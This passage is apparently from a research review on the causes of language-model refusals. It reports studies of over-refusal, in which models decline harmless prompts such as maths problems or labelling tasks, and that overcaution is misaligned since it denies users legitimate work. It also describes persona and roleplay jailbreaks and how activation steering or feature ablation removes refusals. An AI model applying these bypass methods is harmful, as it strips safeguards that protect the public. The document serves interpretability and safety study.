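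Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, come closer to a known cause. They took models that seldom refused and fine-tuned them to refuse a set of harmful requests. They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from those same requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about opening it legally. Further rewrites moved progressively away from the original. These are the refusal rates for a version of Llama 3 that also trained on harmless prompts with ordinary answers:

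| Harmless test prompts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One element of the content dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Any elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The fine-tuning clearly caused these refusals. Rewording a request made almost no difference, but removing people, objects or actions from it did. The model therefore seems to have learned to refuse requests with similar content, though the rewordings often kept important nouns such as "filing cabinet".

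Fine-tuned models can also refuse requests with no obvious similarity to the harmful training prompts. In another experiment, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. Replacing those examples with 248 harmless versions of the harmful training requests, each with a helpful answer, reduced this to 1% and cut refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from nearly 100% to 59%. So the choice of harmless examples affects how far refusal spreads, even to requests that don't resemble them.

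Xue and colleagues also found that the harmless prompts a fine-tuned model refused had activations closer to those of the harm-removed training requests. They interpret this as evidence that the resemblance causes the refusals. But the model refuses the harm-removed requests too, and two prompts that a model is about to refuse should have similar late-layer activations whatever the reason.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes a general explanation for this spread. Training a model on one prompt also changes its responses to others, especially those it treats as similar. By the paper's measure, toxic and merely toxic-looking prompts remained highly similar throughout safety training. This explains how over-refusal can arise, but not whether the prompts are similar in wording, represented harm, or both.

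*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) groups refusals by image-processing models according to whether they cite inadequate evidence, cite safety or give no clear reason. These categories are useful for describing replies, but they don't establish the cause of a refusal, which may differ from the reason the model states.

A better test would use two copies of the same model, each trained to refuse for a known reason. One could learn to refuse any prompt that contains a neutral word, such as "umbrella", with the word equally common in harmful and harmless prompts so that it carries no information about harm. The other could learn to refuse harmful requests, with alarming words equally common in harmful and harmless prompts. A method that can't tell these two models apart shouldn't be trusted to explain a refusal in a model whose training is unknown.

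### Surface matching or mistaken harm recognition

In the word experiments, changing an irrelevant word changes the refusal rate, so surface cues cause some refusals. The word may trigger refusal directly, or it may first make the model represent the request as harmful. Over-refusal is compatible with both explanations, and how often each occurs remains uncertain.

The internal evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless prompts that models refuse tend to look harmless when measured at the end of the instruction, and harm scores were also low in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both results favour a direct effect of surface cues on refusal. However, Joad and colleagues found that the direction for refused XSTest prompts partly resembles the direction for refused harmful prompts, and replies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment refer to stray words as part of the request. The harm measurements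 are more relevant, since the resemblance may only reflect refusal and the replies may be rationalizations. Surface matching therefore looks somewhat more likely for harmless prompts with alarming words in small open models. This doesn't extend to tasks such as translating a dangerous question, where the text itself contains harm for the model to recognize.

An intervention on matched prompts could settle the question. Take a harmless prompt with an alarming word and a twin with a neutral word. Run the alarming version, but hold the model's harm representation at the value it has for the twin. If R is the refusal rate, then:

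- Total effect of the word = R(alarming word, its own harm value) − R(neutral word, its own harm value)
- Direct effect of the word = R(alarming word, the twin's harm value) − R(neutral word, its own harm value)

Suppose the model refuses 60% of the alarming prompts and 10% of their twins, a total effect of 50 percentage points. If it still refuses 55% of the alarming prompts when the harm representation is held at the twin's value, 45 of those points don't depend on represented harm, and surface matching explains most of the over-refusal. If it refuses only 15%, just 5 points don't depend on represented harm, and the main cause is mistaken harm recognition.

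The intervention would have to hold the harm representation fixed through all the later layers, because the model could otherwise rebuild it from the alarming word. It would also have to cover every important harm direction. If it missed one, mistaken harm recognition would look like surface matching. If the supposed harm direction also encoded alarming vocabulary, surface matching would look like mistaken harm recognition. Running the same test on the two specially trained models would show how large these errors are.

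## Experiments that change the assistant's persona

To test whether a refusal is a convention of the assistant's persona, researchers keep the request fixed and change the persona, whereas matched prompts change the request. They can change the persona by telling the model who to be or by steering its activations. If the refusal depends on the persona, it should change when the persona does, while the model's internal representation of the request's harmfulness stays the same.

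### What a persona explanation predicts

A small change to the toy model shows why the harm reading matters. Suppose that

refusal score = gH + P,

where H is how much harm the model represents, g is how much that harm counts under the current character, and P is the character's own tendency to decline this kind of request, whatever its harm. A new character could lower any of the three:

| What the new character lowers | Harm reading | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests the assistant normally declines |
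|---|---|---|---|
| H | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| g | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| P | Unchanged | Falls if P was needed | Falls |

Only the last row is persona convention. The middle row is the gate described earlier.

Measuring harm shows whether the first row applies. Distinguishing the other two requires harmless requests, such as a question about what the model had for breakfast, because a gate scales H and so has little effect when H is close to zero. Most persona experiments use harmful requests, so they are better at finding gates than at finding persona convention.

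### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a measure of how far a model is in its usual character. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their list of 275 roles ran from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each, and every model answered 240 questions under every prompt. That gave 1,200 replies per role. A separate model judged which replies fully took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of those replies to get one vector per role. They also averaged 1,200 replies in the default character. Then:

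Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the role vectors

Moving in the positive direction along the axis makes the model more like its default persona. The axis is also similar to the main direction in which the role vectors vary, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The axis is a difference of averages, so it may capture more than the assistant's persona. A reply counted as fully role-playing only if it didn't mention being an AI, whereas default replies could mention it. The axis could therefore partly encode stock phrases and a plain explanatory style.

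Steering models along the Assistant direction changes what they say about themselves. Lu and colleagues told models to play roles close to the Assistant, such as economist or debugger, and asked who they were. Unsteered, Qwen in the economist role said that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. These questions are harmless, so a change in how the model represents harm can't explain the different answers. But the unsteered reply was an honest answer, not a refusal, so this is only indirect evidence about refusal.

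The harmful requests were 1,100 prompts from a set of persona jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful replies to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the bare questions, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreak prompts. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies considerably, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was asked in character how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it proposed sabotage without steering and boycotts with steering. The Assistant end of the axis seems to promote harmless behaviour in general, and refusing is a small part of that.

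A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far. If v is the axis scaled to length one and τ is a minimum, then:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation that extends 3 units along v is raised to 5, and one that extends 8 units stays the same. Capping activations at several layers this way cut harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

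Distance from the Assistant is still a poor predictor of whether a particular character will refuse. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a role in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

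The reading also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two separate English extractions agreed at 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state fell below the minimum that suits English. Someone using the English axis to diagnose a refusal in Swahili might conclude that the model had left its usual character when only the language had changed.

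The choice of axis made less difference to behaviour. Under a roleplay jailbreak in nine languages, steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. When steering away, the effect of each language's own axis was only 2.1 percentage points larger than that of the English axis.

These experiments show that changing the assistant's persona affects whether it complies, which all three explanations in the table predict. None of the experiments measured whether the model still represented the requests as harmful.

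### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li tested the connection between persona and refusal more directly, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a "compliant persona" vector from two sets of system prompts, one instructing the model to give full, direct answers and the other instructing it to withhold, evade or refuse. They added the vector at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts. In further runs, they removed the persona direction at one layer, or added the refusal direction as well.

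| Condition | Llama: refusal / bypass / neither | Qwen: refusal / bypass / neither |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% / 1.0% / 1.6% | 69.0% / 5.1% / 25.9% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% / 42.2% / 56.2% | 31.9% / 30.0% / 38.0% |
| … and removed at layer 18 | 1.9% / 46.0% / 52.1% | 28.1% / 40.9% / 31.0% |
| … and removed at layer 20 | 96.8% / 1.6% / 1.6% | 67.1% / 6.4% / 26.5% |
| … and removed at layer 22 | 85.9% / 10.2% / 3.8% | 75.7% / 12.8% / 11.5% |
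| … and removed at layer 24 | 49.8% / 18.8% / 31.3% | 38.3% / 27.8% / 33.9% |
| … and random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% / 44.4% / 54.0% | 32.3% / 30.4% / 37.4% |
| … and refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% / 95.8% / 1.6% | 23.0% / 66.1% / 10.9% |
| … and refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% / 30.7% / 26.5% | 69.6% / 16.9% / 13.4% |

A reply counts as a refusal here if it opens with a stock refusal phrase. Any other reply counts as a bypass if at least one of two classifiers labeled it harmful. Zhong and Li call the rest "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic. That description is probably too strong, because over a quarter of the unsteered Qwen's replies fall into this class, and both models answered all 50 harmless test prompts coherently with the persona vector added. Some of Llama's 56.2% in this class may well be evasive or harmless answers, or refusals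 in unusual words. Either way, fewer than half of the lost refusals became harmful compliance.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector doesn't simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine between them is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Both are nearly perpendicular to an Assistant Axis extracted by a method like Lu and colleagues' (cosines of 0.10 and 0.13 for the persona vector, −0.12 and −0.06 for the refusal direction).

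Cancellation can matter even with a small cosine if the steering is strong. Adding the persona vector at strength 3 pushed against refusal in Llama with a strength of 3 × 0.18 = 0.54, compared with 2 on a similar scale for the early refusal vector. Cancellation could explain part of the effect, though probably not most of it.

The label "persona" is also debatable. The two sets of system prompts differ mainly in whether they tell the model to answer, and hardly in the identity they give it. One would expect a vector computed as "answer fully" minus "withhold and refuse" to affect refusals. The vector's low cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis also suggests that it has little to do with the assistant's identity.

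### Where the persona vector acts

Zhong and Li conclude that persona controls whether late layers express refusal, not whether the model computes it. Most of their evidence comes from removing the persona direction at different layers. They take the recovery at layers 20 to 22, and its absence at layer 18, as evidence that the effect occurs in a late band of layers.

The layer 20 result follows from the arithmetic. If the researchers add a times the unit vector v and immediately remove everything along v, they get:

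(h + av) − ((h + av) · v)v = h − (h · v)v

The removal eliminates both the added amount a and the model's own activity along v at that layer. Refusal returns to 96.8% because the steering is gone. At layer 18, the removal comes before the addition, so it cannot remove the added amount. Any vector that suppresses refusal when added at layer 20 would produce the same two results.

The layer 20 run also tests whether ordinary, unsteered refusals depend on the persona direction. It removes the model's natural activity along that direction, and refusal hardly changes in either model (97.4% to 96.8%, and 69.0% to 67.1%). If Llama normally refused because its activations were shifted towards the withholding end of the direction, refusals should have fallen. The result gives no sign of such dependence at layer 20, but it isn't conclusive, because later layers might have restored the shift.

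Removing the persona direction at layer 22 is a better test of where the added vector works, because two layers have processed the vector by then. This restored 88% of the refusals Llama had lost, so most of the vector's influence still lay along the persona direction. At layer 24, removal restored only 50%. The layers in between apparently convert much of the added signal into other activity, which removing the original direction doesn't undo. Removing the random direction restored nothing, as expected, since it is almost perpendicular to the added vector. A stronger control would add a different refusal-suppressing vector at layer 20 and check whether recovery changes differently across layers.

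The experiments that add refusal are weaker evidence than they seem. Adding refusal at layer 14 didn't restore it, which Zhong and Li take as a sign that the persona acts later. But combining that addition with the persona change seems to have broken the model's output. One safety classifier flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, while a separate judge gave them an average of 0.01 out of 3 for harmful information. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may introduce a different failure, and they rely on the removals instead. Adding refusal at layer 22 restored some refusals, but an addition that late might just produce refusal words, regardless of what had blocked the original signal.

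Zhong and Li didn't measure harm recognition. However, a vector added at layer 20 can't change what earlier layers compute from the prompt, so any representation of harm that those layers had formed was still there. Llama stopped refusing anyway, which means that an early representation of harm isn't enough for refusal once later activity has changed enough. This supports a modest version of the claim, but it doesn't show that persona acts only on expression, because Zhong and Li added the vector too late to affect early harm recognition. A character set by a system prompt can influence the model from its first layers, so its effect on harm recognition has to be measured.

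### Roleplay and the reading of harm

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four roleplay framings, each combining a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions, and put harmful requests inside them. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic and form. Without roleplay, the refusal rate for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark. With roleplay, it fell to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four framings.

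For each group of requests, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless versions from that for the harmful ones, first without roleplay (r) and then with it (δ). The score for how much of the original difference survives is:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

If r = (4, 0) and δ = (3, 1), then ρ = 12/16 = 0.75. They calculated the score over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens just before the reply. These are the results in the late layers of three models, using requests from AdvBench:

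| Requests refused without roleplay | Score at the request | Score just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay removed the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| The model still refused | not compared here | 0.26–0.30 |

The refusal disappears while the harm score at the request stays high, as the persona account predicts, but the high score is weak evidence that the model recognizes harm. A harmful request and its harmless counterpart differ in the same words inside and outside the roleplay, so the score may largely reflect that wording. A harm probe that passed the wording tests in the previous section would provide stronger evidence.

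The score before the reply might also be low because roleplay surrounds the request with a lot of other text, which could make any difference between two requests fade by the time the reply begins. The second row of the table is partial evidence against this explanation, because those prompts also contained roleplay and their scores were two to three times as high. The fading is therefore associated with lost refusals and isn't only due to length.

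The main comparison also had a confound, because the prompts without roleplay included a system message calling the model a helpful assistant and the roleplay prompts did not. Gemma's template doesn't accept system messages, so neither of its conditions had one. Its scores still followed a similar pattern (0.80 and 0.11), so the pattern doesn't depend on that message, at least in Gemma.

To test causation, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast back at the tokens before the reply. With the best settings, the models refused every request they had stopped refusing under roleplay, but the researchers had chosen those settings using the same requests. In later tests on separate requests, they shifted the activations at those tokens towards their average when the scenario text was absent. This generally raised refusals, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 percentage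 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so the edits control refusal without restoring a response specific to harm.

The most relevant experiment measured how a jailbreak's scenario, task instructions and persona text each affect compliance. Across four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona text to both raised it by only 12.4. The persona text was added last, when compliance had less room to rise, so the comparison may understate its effect. Even so, much of the effect of what people call persona jailbreaks seems to come from the scenario and the instructions, so compliance under roleplay doesn't necessarily result from a change in the model's character.

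*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also separates the effects of roleplay and refusal, in a non-transformer language model. The harmful-response rate was 79.5% after suppressing the direction added by a roleplay framing, 38.0% after strengthening refusal alone, and 17.5% after doing both. Removing the role didn't restore refusal, so refusal in this model isn't simply the default when it isn't playing another character. The roleplay direction opposes the refusal direction in the non-transformer models but partly aligns with it in the transformers, so results from one design may not carry over to the other.

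*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona initially followed more harmful requests than usual and also refused more harmless ones. Lowering g can explain the first change but not the second, so changing the persona doesn't act like a simple gate either. The extra refusals might come from the persona's own P, or from instructions that make ordinary questions look strange. As conversations went on, the models' treatment of harmful requests drifted back towards normal.

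*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports another case where the effect of steering depended on the persona. Steering along one direction raised compliance with the most harmful requests from 0% to 95% when the system prompt assigned an evil persona. Under the Assistant persona, the same steering gave 45% compliance. The paper concludes that compliance follows from a shift in persona, since the steering also made the evil persona more evil on questions where there was nothing to refuse. But the Assistant's replies stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale at every steering strength, so its compliance needs another explanation.

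### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Refusals to answer harmless questions are a stronger candidate for persona convention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an unknown name, and the model apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers instead gave it the start of a plain sentence, outside any conversation, it completed the sentence with pickleball.

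An attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contributed to an output and how much each contributed, showed that a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. These features were activated by features for unfamiliar names and by features that are active on almost any prompt laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant. In this account, the model tends to decline whenever it is the assistant, and answers only if something suppresses that tendency. When the same question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed it, and the model said basketball.

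The circuit can be written as a sum, with A for the assistant features, U for unfamiliar names and K for known answers:

"can't answer" activity = A + U − K

If A = 6, Batkin might have U = 4 and K = 0, for a total of 10, and the model declines. Jordan might have U = 0 and K = 8, for a total of −2, and the model answers. These invented numbers illustrate how the assistant features can contribute to a refusal without deciding it. They are equally active in both cases, and the difference comes from what the model knows.

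Interventions support much of this. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a sport, apparently at random, and suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it sound unsure. The same circuit helps explain why Claude, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named one he didn't write. Some known-answer features were active, presumably because his name was familiar, and suppressing them led Claude to decline.

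Other results fit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question didn't cause a refusal, and most effects needed interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The assistant features also may or may not represent a character. They respond to the layout of a conversation, which might be only a surface cue. Researchers could test this by keeping the layout but assigning a character who likes to guess, or by describing a cautious assistant in ordinary prose without conversation markers. If the default refusal followed the character rather than the layout, it would be a convention of the persona. Suppressing the assistant features on the Batkin question would show how much they contribute to the refusal.

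This default may have little to do with refusals of dangerous requests, for which Claude has separate features. Joad and colleagues also found that refusals for lack of ability form a different cluster from safety refusals. In a more controlled comparison by Son and colleagues, probes for safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes for knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. So although the two kinds of refusal share a direction, a probe trained on unanswerable questions is of little use for diagnosing why a model refused a harmful request.

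### Refusals in base models

Base models have learned to predict text but haven't had post-training, when developers give a model most of its assistant character. They still refuse some harmful requests, which might be surprising if refusal belongs to that character. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests.

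In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Adding it caused refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

One objection is that these base models had seen chatbot text. Qwen and Gemma came out after ChatGPT, when its refusals were already widely available online, and their developers may have filtered the training data or added synthetic text. LLaMA 1 avoids this problem because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or isn't able.

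Results are less uniform in other models. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through its published training stages. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and the chat version 98%. Removing the chat model's refusal direction reduced its refusals to 1%, but removing the base model's direction from the chat model left them at 95%. The paper takes this as evidence that post-training changes the refusal direction. That may be right, but the base model answers most harmful requests, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects harmful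 content more than refusal.

Base-model refusals refute one version of the persona account, in which post-training creates the assistant and its refusals together from nothing, but not the broader idea that refusing belongs to a character. Kissane and colleagues laid out their prompts as conversations, usually with a speaker labelled "assistant", so a model that predicts text could refuse because assistants in its training data tend to refuse. When Lu and colleagues steered base models along the Assistant Axis, the models increasingly completed descriptions of themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This is compatible with this explanation of refusals and suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly out of human characters the model already knew.

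A comment on Kissane and colleagues' post reports a small but suggestive test. Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt opened by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant. No training took place in between, so the description caused the increase. However, many of these refusals were incompetent, and the comment gives no rate for harmless requests. If Pythia also refused harmless requests under that description, the result would point to a convention of the assistant persona. If it didn't, the harm in the requests must have mattered too. Another commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Running the same requests under both labels, with a harm probe, would be an easy way to test the persona account.

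The Pythia result also makes low refusal rates in base models hard to interpret. A base model may refuse rarely because it hasn't learned to, or because the prompt didn't make clear which character was speaking.

### Identity words as cues or roles

Research on prompts often uses *persona* differently, to mean a demographic identity. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models with 15 such identities on three harmless labelling tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is.

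The identity mentioned in the prompt affected how often the models refused. Averaged over the models and the two more sensitive tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for prompts that mentioned a Black person and 12.34% for those that mentioned a White person, compared with 4.32% for a man and 4.24% for an able-bodied person. In Gemma 2 9B, including an identity raised the refusal rate on the offensiveness task from almost zero to 13.18%.

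These look like persona effects, but the prompts didn't give the model a persona. They asked how a person with a given identity would label the text. The assistant's character therefore stayed the same, and a request about somebody else's judgement took the place of a request for the model's own. All three causes of refusal are plausible:

- The word "Black" might act as a surface cue.
- The model might represent the request as harmful because it invites a stereotype. The high rate for White people fits this, although it fits a cue from any racial term equally well.
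- The model might decline because an AI shouldn't speak for people. One of the replies the authors quote says that the model is an AI without personal opinions.

An identity word isn't enough by itself to make Llama 3 8B refuse. The model refused 23.45% of the offensiveness prompts and 0.06% of those about whether one sentence follows from another, though both sets contained the same identities. An identity word could still trigger refusals in combination with insults in the text or the word "offensive" in the instruction.

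The wording of the refusals might have helped to separate the causes, though imperfectly. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues describe five types of refusal, including those that cite an inability to adopt the persona and those that cite inappropriate content, but they counted refusals by matching opening phrases and didn't report each type's share. They also found that the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona's identity.

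A better experiment would use three versions of each prompt: one with no identity, one that mentions the identity without assigning it, and one that tells the model to answer as that person. Suppose the refusal rates were 2%, 12% and 13%. Mentioning the identity would account for 10 of the 11 extra percentage points, and assigning the role would account for only 1. If the rates were 2%, 3% and 13%, the role would account for 10. Even then, researchers would need a harm reading for each version, because a model told to play a member of a group may treat the instruction itself as offensive and refuse before it takes on any character.

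## Features and neurons whose removal stops a refusal

Removing the refusal direction stops a refusal whatever caused it, because the causes largely contribute to one signal. Removing a single SAE feature or neuron could reveal more about the cause, because it removes only one contribution. Suppose a feature for weapons adds 6 points to the signal, a feature for the word "kill" adds 3, and the model refuses when the total reaches 5. Ablating the refusal direction removes all 9 points. Ablating the weapons feature leaves 3, so the model complies, whereas ablating the "kill" feature leaves 6, so it still refuses.

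Researchers test a feature or neuron's role in refusal in two ways. In a necessity test, they remove it from a run in which the model refused and check whether the model still refuses. In a sufficiency test, they activate it in a run where the model would have answered and check whether the model now refuses. A feature or neuron that only produces the words "I can't" could pass both tests, so neither test identifies the reason for the refusal.

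### Harm features and refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that control refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they considered features close to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on how the reply begins. Only 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared in every category, much like the shared core that Joad and colleagues describe. Yeo and colleagues call the features found in every category refusal features and the remaining, more specialised ones harm features.

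Suppressing the refusal features produced harmful answers much more often than suppressing the harm features did, even when the harm features came from the same category as the request. In Llama, suppressing harm features alone had little effect.

Harm features may still matter, because the researchers held each set of features at its original values while they suppressed the other. If harm features cause refusals mainly by activating refusal features, the model should keep refusing when only the harm features are suppressed. The experiment therefore measures only the influence that harm features have by other routes, which seems to be larger in Gemma.

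A second experiment left the refusal features free to respond. The random sets in this table were 100 times as large as the sets of harm features:

| Effect of suppression | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal-feature activity, harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal-feature activity, random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Fall in the probability of opening with "I", harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
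| Fall in the probability of opening with "I", random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The harm features drive the refusal features in these two models, but the link may be weaker elsewhere. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding a harm direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely when read out at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output.

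The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less well supported than the link between the two sets, because they depend on how many categories a feature appears in, not on what it represents. All seven categories were harmful, so a feature for danger in general would appear in every one and be labelled a refusal feature. A specialised feature might respond to a word rather than a harm. Yeo and colleagues observe that the features often match the token they are active on, such as "bomb". Suppressing the same features on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as the Python question, would help to show what they represent.

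The suppression was also stronger than removal. In the second experiment, the researchers multiplied each harm feature's value by −3, so a feature at 5 went to −15, a change of 20. Removal would have set it to 0, a change of 5. The results show that harm features can influence refusal, but they probably overstate how much the model's refusals depend on those features in normal use.

### What the sparse probes detect

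Yeo and colleagues also trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar requests were harmful but reworded to look harmless, and the researchers kept only those that the model answered. One probe used the model's full activations and the other used only the refusal features:

| Model | Probe | Score on plain harmful requests | Score on disguised harmful requests |
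|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Full activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama | Full activations | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The sparse probes look far better, but a low score may not mean a worse probe. The model didn't refuse the disguised requests, so the paper counts a probe as correct if it classes them with the harmless ones. Llama's full probe scored 0.03 because it labelled 97% of these harmful requests as harmful. It may have detected the harm accurately, or it may label almost anything unfamiliar as harmful. The test set included no harmless requests that could settle this, and a probe on random features scored much the same in Llama (0.99 and 0.01).

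The sparse probes seem to predict whether the model will refuse. This is useful for monitoring, but someone diagnosing a refusal already knows that the model refused.

### Backups that stay dormant

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied the same two models one prompt at a time. For each harmful prompt, they looked for a set of features whose removal makes the model answer, and pruned the features that made little difference to get a minimal feature set. Across 861 prompts, they found 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing them led to harmful answers on about 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

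Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive (had a value of zero) on prompts where the search had marked them as critical. When the researchers removed only the active features, the number of prompts with harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that removing some active features lets inactive ones become active and sustain the refusal.

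A backup of this kind defeats simple diagnosis. Suppose a model refuses at 10 points, and a backup supplies 11 points only when the main feature is missing:

| Removed | Main feature | Backup | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 | Refuses |
| Main feature | 0 | 11 | 11 | Refuses |
| Backup | 12 | 0 | 12 | Refuses |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Complies |

The main feature causes the refusal, yet removing it has no visible effect. Testing one feature at a time would therefore wrongly rule out both it and the backup. The backup's activation is zero until the main feature is removed, so a probe cannot detect it beforehand, whereas both inputs in the earlier toy model with two sufficient causes were active and could be read.

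Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measuring individual units in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Their main example comes from GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model, and does not involve refusal. Three attention heads help the model choose the right name to complete a sentence. Removing all three lowers its preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate.

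Gong and colleagues measure each unit's effect twice, once with the main units present and once with them removed, and look for units whose effect grows. In the table above, removing the backup lowers the total by 0 when the main units are present and by 11 when they are removed. This method identified GPT-2's known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher must already know the main units. When Gong and colleagues started from the wrong heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Someone diagnosing a refusal is usually still trying to find its main cause.

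Prakash and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much backups weaken a necessity test. Removing only the active features failed on about 38% of the prompts in Llama where removing the full set had worked, and on about 64% in Gemma. Suppose a researcher removes a harm feature and the refusal persists. Without backups, this would rule that feature out as the cause. If backups take over at the rates above, the odds in favour of harm recognition over an unrelated cause would fall only to 0.38 times their earlier value in Llama and 0.64 times in Gemma, so the Gemma result would be very weak evidence against harm recognition.

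### Are they really backups?

In Llama, 74% of the redundant features became active on template tokens after the active features were ablated, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, and a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so features that become active there can't be spare detectors of harm in the request. More likely, the ablation disturbed a token that every later token can attend to. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

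The features can still influence refusal. When Prakash and colleagues increased their activation on the opening marker in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called it "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher values it refused to answer. Gemma's redundant features also became active on a wider range of tokens, and only 16% of their activity was on the opening marker, so some of them may be backups in the ordinary sense.

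Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation for apparent backups. On their account, the unit that seems to take over was working all along, but against the main signal. They model its contribution as

contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the main signal (1 in a normal run, 0 when a researcher has removed it) and γ is a fixed number. If own = 1 and γ = −5, the unit contributes −4 in a normal run and +1 after the removal. Suppose the main unit supplies 14 points. The total falls from 10 to 1, so the main unit appears to have supplied only 9.

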